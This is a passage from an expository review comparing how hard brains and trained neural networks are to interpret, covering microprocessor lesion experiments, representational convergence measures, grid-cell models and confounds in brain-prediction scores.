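| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (early) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 (intermediate) | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex (later) | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In this last area, textures produced the stronger response for about the first 90 milliseconds, and objects produced the stronger response from about 110 milliseconds. A label could therefore fit one part of a neuron's response but not another. The image networks that Wang and Ponce tested had no such shift over time, and units in every layer responded more strongly to the optimised textures than to the optimised objects.

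Wang and Ponce consider two explanations for why a neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. It could represent unrelated things in superposition, or it could detect a small feature that all three share. They favour the second. To test it, they estimated which parts of each image accounted for the activity. These parts matched better between the two images from the same site than between images from different sites, with median correlations of 0.13 and 0.004. The difference is very unlikely to be chance, but 0.13 is a weak correlation. A more general measure of similarity gave 0.414 for images from the same site and 0.397 for images from different sites, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

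There is good evidence that shared local features exist, but they may explain only part of what a neuron responds to. Wang and Ponce don't rule out superposition. Many of their recording sites picked up several neurons at once, so a site could seem to respond to a wider mix of features than any one of its neurons does.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscientists' methods on a microprocessor, which engineers understand at every level, from the transistors to the overall flow of logic. They could therefore check whether the methods gave a wrong explanation. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles, and treated three video games as its behaviours.

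"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether each of three games would still start. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. By the usual logic of such experiments, a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong might be called a "Donkey Kong transistor".

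Jonas and Kording call this finding grossly misleading, because the transistors implement simple functions such as adding binary digits. A transistor might help to carry a 1 to the next digit. If only one game needs that carry to start, removing the transistor stops only that game. The experiment correctly shows that the game needs the transistor, but the transistor isn't specialized for that game, whose instructions are stored outside the chip.

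Other methods had similar trouble. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the pixel on the screen, as a visual neuron's might, although they had no direct role in setting it. Reducing the activity of all the transistors to a few main patterns did reveal the clock signal that synchronizes the chip. But none of the methods recovered the hierarchy an engineer would describe, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and memory registers, and these carry out a program's instructions. The data were complete and free of noise, so collecting more would not have helped.

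Jonas and Kording limit their conclusion to methods used naively, and a chip is an unusually harsh test. Removing a single transistor stopped everything in about 44% of cases, while brains and networks usually survive the loss of a neuron. The ideal explanation of a brain may also differ from that of a chip. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a brain has a hierarchy of modules like a chip's. If it doesn't, methods that fail to find one in a chip could still suit a brain.

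Researchers who study networks have had the same problem locating functions. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes experiments in which an intervention wrongly linked part of a network to a function, and others in which changing weights outside the identified part changed the same behaviour. It concludes that neuroscientists should trust these methods less in brains too.

### Fitting without rules

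The chip has an orderly design, even if the methods miss it. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) argues that brains may not have one. It argues that brains and artificial networks both adjust a huge number of connections to fit a huge number of examples, without discovering the rules that produced the examples. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains roughly 300 million adjustable connections, about 6,000 for each of its 50,000 neurons. The paper compares this fitting to evolution, which adapts organisms without any plan.

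The argument depends on the difference between filling in gaps and going beyond the data. Suppose someone records the value of x² at every tenth from 0 to 10 and joins neighbouring points with straight lines. Between the points, the lines are off by at most 0.0025, so they work almost as well as x² itself. But if the last line is extended to x = 20, it gives 299 instead of 400. Hasson and colleagues think rich experience covers the world so densely that most new situations fall between old ones, so filling in gaps is enough.

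Hasson and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition network that trained on 200 million photographs of 8 million people. It could then recognise people who were not in its training data, with 95–99% accuracy on common tests. They argue that if the training data had included no East Asian faces, the network would be worse at recognising them, much as people tend to be worse at recognising faces from unfamiliar groups. They also argue that experiments which vary only a few factors tend to find those factors in the brain, so the resulting models describe the experiment as much as the brain.

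However, blind fitting can also produce a readable result. The small network that learned modular addition did so by fitting examples, and its rule can be written in one line. Hasson and colleagues' account is more plausible for faces, where nobody knows a short rule, than for arithmetic. They accept that direct fit falls short on some high-level cognitive tasks. People also learn from much less data than the face network and recognise only about 5,000 faces. Hasson and colleagues predict that the network would perform more like a person if it trained on that many faces.

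Crook and Kästner's *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* addresses a related worry, that neuroscientists who model the brain with deep networks are exchanging one black box for another. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta had argued that even if researchers could write out all of a trained network's equations, these would have too many complicated terms to be as intelligible as older models. Crook and Kästner agree that such a model may be hard to understand, but argue that scientists want to understand the brain, not the model. A difficult model can still help them make rough predictions, answer a range of questions and plan interventions. This answers the claim that opaque models are useless to neuroscientists, but it doesn't make direct fit any less opaque. Researchers still have to interpret the model, and they may not succeed.

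### What researchers can measure

A model network is useful partly because researchers can do things to it that they can't do to a brain. Barrett and colleagues list many of these advantages:

| | Network | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | every unit, on any input | a small sample of neurons |
| Connections | every weight | complete maps only for small animals |
| Switching neurons off | any unit or combination, exactly | difficult for chosen single neurons |
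| Past experience | every training example | mostly unknown |
| How it learned | a known update rule | partly understood |

Researchers can also copy a network, remove a neuron from one copy and give both copies the same input, but they can't run a brain twice from the same state. The brain's neurons are also noisy. If a neuron fires an average of 10 spikes for one picture and 11 for another, and its spikes occur at random, a researcher would need to show each picture about 84 times for the difference to be twice its standard error. In a network without added randomness, one run with each picture is enough to measure the difference.

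These advantages have not made large networks transparent. A shortage of measurements therefore can't be the only reason brains are hard to read, and a complete recording of a brain would probably leave much of it unexplained.

In some respects, though, brains are easier to read. The fibres that connect neurons take up space and use energy, which favours short connections, and in many areas neighbouring neurons respond to similar things, so a neuron's position is a clue to what it does. Position gives no such clue in an ordinary layer of a network, because swapping any two neurons along with their weights doesn't change the output. Brain neurons also come in many types with different shapes, chemistry and connections, and most of them only excite or only inhibit the neurons they connect to. Researchers can use genetic methods to switch off one type in a mouse. The neurons in a layer of a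 network usually all apply the same function, and one neuron can excite some of its targets and inhibit others.

Evolution adds a complication that networks don't have. Unlike a network's random initial weights, a brain's starting structure is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, and there is no step-by-step record of that process. Some parts of the brain now do work that they could not have evolved for. In people who can read, for example, one patch of the visual cortex responds strongly to written words, although writing is only about 5,000 years old. "Word area" is a useful label for what this patch does in a literate adult, but explaining why it is there and how it works also requires knowing what it did before people could read.

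## Why networks and brains resemble each other: shared solutions or coincidence

A network and a brain can have similar activity, and they can be hard to interpret in similar ways. Most research compares activity. For instance, researchers test whether each responds similarly to two photographs of dogs and differently to a photograph of a truck. These comparisons provide little evidence about whether networks and brains are hard to interpret for the same reasons.

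Rotating a layer, as described earlier, makes its neurons harder to read one at a time but leaves the distance between its responses to any two inputs unchanged, so a measure based on distances would rate the original and rotated layers as identical. The same methods can also fail on two systems that are not alike. Several standard neuroscience methods gave misleading results on the microprocessor in Jonas and Kording's experiment, although its design has little in common with a brain's.

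### Three explanations

According to the shared-solutions hypothesis, networks and brains arrive at similar solutions because they face similar problems under similar constraints. If so, the resemblance should grow as the task gets harder and persist when the network's design changes.

According to the coincidence hypothesis, the resemblance is an accident or a result of how experimenters trained the network or measured the similarity. If so, it should disappear when they make different but equally reasonable choices.

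A third possibility is that networks inherited their brain-like properties from brains. Many image networks search for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. They descend from a 1980 design by Kunihiko Fukushima, who took the idea from experiments on the visual cortex. Language models learn from text people wrote, and image networks from photographs people took and labelled. If this explanation is right, the resemblance should be weaker in networks that have an unrelated design or learn from data people had no part in making.

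### Why a hard task might force similar solutions

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) argue that the harder a task is, the more alike the systems that can do it are likely to be. They call task A harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B.

Suppose a network has to tell a black circle from a black square on a grey background. If the square always covers more pixels, the network can add up the darkness of the whole image. It could also count corners, or check one pixel that only the square covers. Adding up darkness fails if the shapes vary in size, and checking one pixel fails if they move around. Recognising a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs rules out many more shortcuts, and Cao and Yamins think the methods that remain may have a lot in common with primate vision.

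The main evidence is that networks trained only to label photographs can predict the activity of neurons in three areas of the monkey visual system (V1, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex) at least as well as models fitted directly to the neural recordings. Untrained networks, shallower networks and layers matched to the wrong brain area all did worse. Cao and Yamins argue that such success would be a wild coincidence if the networks and the brain had nothing important in common. They compare this reasoning to the discovery of DNA's structure, where the X-ray photographs would have been very unlikely to fit Watson and Crick's model if the real molecule had been quite different.

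The philosopher Colin Howson pointed out that we can infer a theory is right from its successful predictions only if we also assume that a wrong theory would probably have failed. The case that networks and brains share solutions therefore depends on how easily a wrong model can predict neural activity.

Cao and Yamins accept that their principle is a tautology. It also concerns the number of solutions more than their variety. Infinitely many numbers satisfy "x² is at most 100" and only two satisfy "x² is exactly 100", but those two, 10 and −10, are as far apart as any two solutions of the easier condition. Networks trained on modular addition are a practical example, since researchers still disagree about whether they all use the same algorithm.

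The same uncertainty arises in evolution. If only a few mechanisms can do a job, unrelated animals should arrive at similar ones, as several lineages did with fins for swimming. If many can, the one an animal has may be an accident of history, and there is no reason to expect a network trained on the same task to match it. Observing a single solution in nature doesn't tell us which case applies. Cao and Yamins suggest using difficult, realistic tasks and networks only just large enough for them, because spare capacity allows more solutions. Consistent with this, Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks for the same task had far more possible explanations.

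### Do networks converge on one picture of the world?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow and improve, even if some are trained on images and others on text, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

One way to compare an image network with a language model is to give the image network 1,024 pictures and the language model their captions. For each picture, researchers list the ten others with the closest activations in the image network. They do the same for the captions in the language model and count how many items the two lists share. Two unrelated networks would share about 1% of their neighbours (10 ÷ 1,023), whatever the size of the networks. This is a local measure, whereas global measures, such as centred kernel alignment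 (CKA), compare the whole arrangement of the inputs.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that global measures give larger networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. One reason is width. For n inputs and two sets of purely random activations in d dimensions, the usual version of CKA is roughly

d ÷ (n + d)

With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 for 100 dimensions and 0.5 for 1,000 dimensions. The other reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. If each unrelated pair of layers had a 1% chance of exceeding some score, independently of the others, two 4-layer networks would exceed it somewhere 15% of the time and two 20-layer networks 98% of the time. (Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller.)

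To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. They took the level τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded and rescaled the real score s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) ÷ (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Calibration turns a raw score of 0.6 into 0.2 if τ is 0.5. Gröger and colleagues calibrated the scores of 204 pairs of image and language models. Before calibration, the correlation between a pair's CKA score and the ability of its language model was 0.86. Afterwards it was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in CKA scores with model size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore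 propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on these local relationships.

Calibration can also reverse a trend, so it does not settle the argument. Suppose the raw score rises from 0.5 in small networks to 0.6 in large ones, while the chance level τ rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The calibrated score then falls from 0.29 to 0.2. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that such a reversal can happen without any change in the representations, and suggests that conflicting conclusions about the same models may come from the criteria researchers used. The count of shared neighbours is less prone to this problem because its chance level is the same for every pair of layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies one calibration procedure to every measure it compares, so any disagreement between them at least cannot come from using different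 corrections.

The agreement about neighbours is good evidence that separately trained networks have something in common, but it doesn't show whether they reached the same solution independently or got it from a common source. A person captioning two pictures of dogs will probably use "dog" in both captions. The language model receives similar text because a human brain had already put the pictures in the same category.

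Convergence among networks also differs from convergence between networks and brains, which Huh and colleagues mention only briefly. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) states the missing prediction. If certain factors push networks towards an ideal model of reality, and brains share that model, then each factor should also make networks more similar to brains.

Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner tested a related idea with image networks of many designs. They separated the dimensions of activity that recur across the networks from those specific to one network, and compared both with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The recurring dimensions matched the visual cortex best, and fewer than ten of a network's most common dimensions preserved most of its similarity to the brain. We would expect this if many different systems arrive at the same useful dimensions, and it counts against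 the idea that one particular design causes the resemblance. It is weaker evidence against the idea that networks inherit the resemblance from their data, since these networks learned from photographs too. It also implies that much of a network's activity may have no counterpart in the brain, or none that scans can detect.

### Grid cells as a test case

A more specific resemblance to explain involves grid cells, which are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many places in a room, and these places form a lattice of equilateral triangles. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, the cells' lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. The spacing increases by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next.

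Neuroscientists think grid cells help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Several teams trained networks to do this. In a typical setup, a simulated animal wanders a square arena 2.2 metres wide. The network receives only the animal's starting position and velocity, and is trained to output its current position.

In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind reported that grid-like units had emerged in a network trained on path integration. Cueva and Wei had also trained a network that developed square grids. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) criticized both results, noting that square grids do not match the brain's triangular ones and that the DeepMind units scored no higher on the standard measure of grid-likeness than smoothed random noise. Sorscher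 and colleagues obtained clear triangular lattices by changing what the network had to report and keeping activations from falling below zero. They concluded that path integration and the grid pattern are linked.

If grids arise whenever a network learns path integration, they are a strong case of a shared solution. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, activation functions, training methods and output codes. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few had even one unit that passed a lenient test for grids. This was despite the researchers concentrating on settings close to those that had produced grids before.

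### Where the grids came from

The way the output encoded position mattered most. Networks that output plain coordinates did not form grids. Neither did networks whose output units each had a bell-shaped response centred on one place, like a simplified place cell (a neuron in the hippocampus that fires in particular locations). Grids appeared when each output unit was excited at its own place and inhibited in a ring around it. Researchers create this response pattern by subtracting a wide bell curve from a narrow one.

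A calculation in one dimension shows why the ring matters. Any response curve is a sum of waves, some of which vary slowly with position and others quickly. The table gives the strength of waves of different frequencies in a bell curve of width 1, and in the same curve after subtracting one that is twice as wide and half as high:

| Waves per 2π units of distance | Bell curve | Bell curve minus the wider one |
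|---|---|---|
| 0 (no variation) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The plain bell curve has no preferred spacing because its strongest component is constant. The subtraction removes that component and leaves a peak near 1, which corresponds to a pattern that repeats about every 6.5 units. In two dimensions, three waves with equal spacing, set 60° apart, add up to a triangular lattice. Doubling the widths of both curves doubles the spacing, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that the width the programmer chose did determine the spacing of the networks' grids. They almost always found only one module, whereas an animal has several.

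The proportions of the two curves also matter. Papers that reported grids described two curves of equal height, but their code used a slightly different function. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks with curves of equal height, grids did not form. In a dense search of the proportions that theory allowed, one run in 1,086 produced better grids than the function in the code, but two runs with the same settings as that run and different random seeds did not. Grids also disappeared when the output units had fields of varied sizes and numbers, as real place cells do, although the networks still tracked position well.

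Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that these results agreed with their published theory, which predicts when grids should appear. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that the theory concerns the output code, not path integration. Sorscher's team had already shown that a network given no information about movement also forms grids when trained on the same outputs. Schaeffer's team added that grids appear only some of the time even where the theory predicts them, and that preventing negative activations increased square grids as well as triangular ones.

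Both sides accept that grids depend on the shape of the networks' outputs, but they disagree about whether that shape is a reasonable biological constraint or a way of building in the result. Evidence from the brain favours the critics on this point. In their review of the dispute, *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) note that plain bell curves fit real place cells better than curves with an inhibitory ring. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, conclude that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in the trained networks.

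### What path integration does explain

Dorrell and Whittington think path integration is still relevant despite the dispute. The need for finely tuned settings does not trouble them, since the brain could use those settings. They also point out that path integration explains well why the grid cells in a module are shifted copies of one another.

Suppose three cells each fire every 30 centimetres along a corridor. X fires at 0, 30 and 60, Y at 10, 40 and 70, and Z at 20, 50 and 80. When an animal moves 10 centimetres to the right, activity shifts from X to Y, from Y to Z, or from Z to X, and the same rule applies anywhere in the corridor. A second module of four cells that each fire every 40 centimetres distinguishes many of the positions that share an active cell in the first module. Together the seven cells distinguish 12 positions, whereas a code with one cell per position would need 12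 cells.

Grid cells in the same module share a firing pattern, shifted in space from cell to cell. This is an inefficient way to represent position alone, because places where one cell's pattern repeats produce identical responses in every other cell in the module. Models that optimise a code for position without path integration can produce triangular lattices, but the lattices fall into two groups rotated by 30° from each other, which experimenters do not see in animals. Adding path integration gives the lattices the same orientation. Path integration therefore appears to explain how grid cells' patterns relate to one another, even if it does not explain why each pattern is a triangular lattice.

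Dorrell and Whittington conclude that several constraints together can produce multiple aligned grid-cell modules. The code must represent position precisely, allow path integration, and keep activity low and non-negative. It must also suit a nonlinear readout, because a linear one gains little from combining modules. Two models meet these conditions, and Schaeffer and colleagues built one of them after criticising earlier grid-cell models. However, their model must also preserve short distances, which itself favours patterns with a particular spacing.

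Even a network with convincing grids may not work as the brain does. In standard trained networks, units that respond in stripes seem to do the path integration, and the network can track position without its grid-like units. In the brain, some cells respond to both a grid and a direction of movement, and their estimated connections have the arrangement needed to shift activity across a module. In mice, damage that selectively disrupted grid cells also impaired path integration. Dorrell and Whittington infer that brains and standard networks seem to use fundamentally different mechanisms, although a researcher who looked only at the pattern of each unit's activity would have concluded that they shared a solution.

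Newer models confirm that some resemblances to the brain persist across more settings than others. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), units resembling place cells appeared under nearly all settings. Periodic units appeared with every random seed tried, but one change of settings cut the number of grid cells in one group of neurons from 58 to 3, and another eliminated them. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) had already reported that grids depend on the output code and that a high learning rate could turn triangular lattices into four-sided ones.

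### How a wrong model can predict a brain

In 2021 Aran Nayebi and colleagues reported that networks trained on path integration also predicted recordings from the entorhinal cortex of mice, almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues found this puzzling because networks of this kind had few grid cells and only one module.

To get such a score, researchers usually fit a linear regression that predicts each recorded neuron from a weighted sum of the network's units, and then test it on data they held back. A network whose activity varies in many independent ways gives the regression more to combine, so it may predict better even if none of its units resembles a neuron. One measure of this variety is

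effective dimensionality = (sum of the variances)² ÷ (sum of the squared variances)

where the variances are those along the main directions of the network's activity. Ten equal variances give 10. If one direction has 91% of the variance and nine others have 1% each, the result is only 1.2.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that prediction scores for the mouse recordings rose roughly in line with the logarithm of this number. Two other groups found the same relationship for vision in macaques and hearing in people. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that the correlation does not prove that dimensionality causes the high scores. Good models and brains might also really share high dimensionality, but that would be a much vaguer similarity than having the same features. The correlation complicates Cao and Yamins' argument, because an untrained network is a fair control only if its activity varies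 in as many ways as a trained network's.

Simpler confounds can also produce high scores. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined well-known results in which language models predicted the brain activity of people reading or listening to language. Brain activity changes slowly, so measurements close together in time are alike. If researchers randomly split these measurements into training and test data, a model can score well using only information about which measurements were close together. Feghhi and colleagues found that a feature encoding only this closeness did better than the language models. When they divided the data more strictly, sentence length and position in the passage accounted for what untrained language models could predict. Those two features and fixed representations of individual words together accounted for most of what a trained model could predict.

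These results weaken the premise that a wrong model would probably fail, so a high score is not enough to establish that brains and language models process sentences in the same way. The two may still have something in common, since both may represent sentence position and word meaning, which are real properties of language.

### How identical features can look different

Similarity measures can also miss a resemblance. For example, two networks might store the same five features at the corners of a pentagon, as in the toy models of superposition, but in different orders. If the order is A, B, C, D, E in one network and A, C, E, B, D in the other, features that are neighbours in the first are not neighbours in the second. When only one feature is on at a time, a suitable readout can recover it from either network. Yet on these inputs the networks' CKA score is exactly 0, and no linear regression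 can predict anything about one network's activations from the other's.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculated the general size of this effect for two networks that store the same n features in m dimensions, each with its own random directions. When m is much smaller than n, CKA and a related measure from neuroscience, representational similarity analysis, both give a score of about m/n. Two networks that represent the same 1,000 features in 100 dimensions therefore score only about 0.1, although a good decoder could still recover all the features from either network if few enough are on at once.

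A pair of networks that shares fewer features can also get a higher score. By the same reasoning, two networks that share only half of their 1,000 features score about 0.17 if each has 500 dimensions, which is higher than the score for the two networks with identical features in 100 dimensions. According to Liu and colleagues, the measures correctly describe how similar the activations are, but that similarity depends on both which features a network represents and how it packs them into its dimensions.

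A sparse autoencoder can partly separate features that a network stores in superposition. When Liu and colleagues compared these recovered features instead of raw activations, similarity increased in their simulations and in trained image and language models. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports similar increases between image networks, and between image networks and brains. We would expect these increases if superposition had obscured shared features. However, an autoencoder produces more features than the layer has neurons, and the larger number alone can improve a regression's fit. An increase is convincing only if it exceeds what the same number of unrelated features would produce.

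Width, depth or simple confounds can therefore make measured similarity too high, and packing can make it too low. These errors may not cancel out, and they affect some networks more than others. Gröger and colleagues cite work by Soni and colleagues showing that the choice of measure can change which models appear most like the brain. A ranking that changes with the measure is weak evidence for any of the three hypotheses.

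### Is the opacity itself similar?

None of these scores measures how hard a network or a brain is to read, so they don't test whether the two are opaque for the same reasons. The shared-solutions hypothesis does not clearly predict that they would be. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of finding ripe apples in colour photographs. Any system that can do this must represent round red objects, but it can spread that representation over its neurons in many ways. How it does so depends on energy use, the number of neurons and the accidents of evolution in a brain, and on the loss and the course of gradient descent in a network. A network and a brain could therefore represent the same things, while their individual neurons respond to mixtures of features for different reasons.

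Brains and trained networks may both be opaque because of how they developed, rather than because they reached similar solutions. Cao and Yamins see no good reason to expect a short formula for a biological system, because any product of repeated optimisation is likely to have a complex form. Brains and networks would then both be hard to describe even if they had nothing else in common. The direct-fit account of Hasson and colleagues leads to a similar expectation.

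The resemblance may also come partly from how researchers study both systems. Network researchers borrowed from neuroscience the practice of describing neurons one at a time, by what excites each one most. If this method suits neither brains nor networks, both will look like a jumble of unrelated responses.

A direct test would compare how well people or AI models can describe neurons and network units. Researchers could show the same pictures to brains and to several networks, recording a few hundred neurons and sampling as many units. They would need to add noise to the units' activations to match the noise in the recordings. The people or models would then describe each neuron or unit without knowing which it was, and the researchers would score the descriptions by how well they predicted responses to new pictures. Similar scores would show that neurons and units are about equally easy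 to describe, but not that the similarity has a common cause. To look for a common cause, the researchers could check whether the same changes, such as more varied pictures or a better choice of variables, make both easier to describe.

### Experiments that could separate the hypotheses

Large networks usually differ from small ones in width, depth, training data and ability all at once, so a trend with size fits several explanations. A better experiment would change one factor at a time and predict the result in advance:

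| What changes | Shared solutions | Coincidence | Common inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task becomes harder | resemblance grows | no consistent change | no consistent change |
| The architecture no longer borrows from the brain | resemblance survives | no consistent change | resemblance fades if the design was the source |
| People no longer make or select the data | resemblance survives | no consistent change | resemblance fades if the data were the source |
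| The measure or an arbitrary setting changes | resemblance survives | resemblance often disappears | resemblance survives |

These predictions are rough. For example, replacing photographs taken by people with video from a robot removes human framing and labels, but may also change how hard the task is. Researchers would have to match the networks' performance across conditions and train networks with every combination of task, architecture and data. Even two versions of each would require eight kinds of network, each trained with several random seeds.

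The grid-cell studies came closest to this design. They kept the task the same and changed the architecture and the output code, which showed that the task alone does not produce grids. But everyone already knew what grid cells look like, so a team could adjust its settings until the right pattern appeared. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the network's design before they have the brain data and predicting something nobody has yet measured. Hand-designed models have passed such tests. They predicted that pairs of grid cells would keep the same relationship to each other across different rooms and states of behaviour, and later recordings confirmed it.
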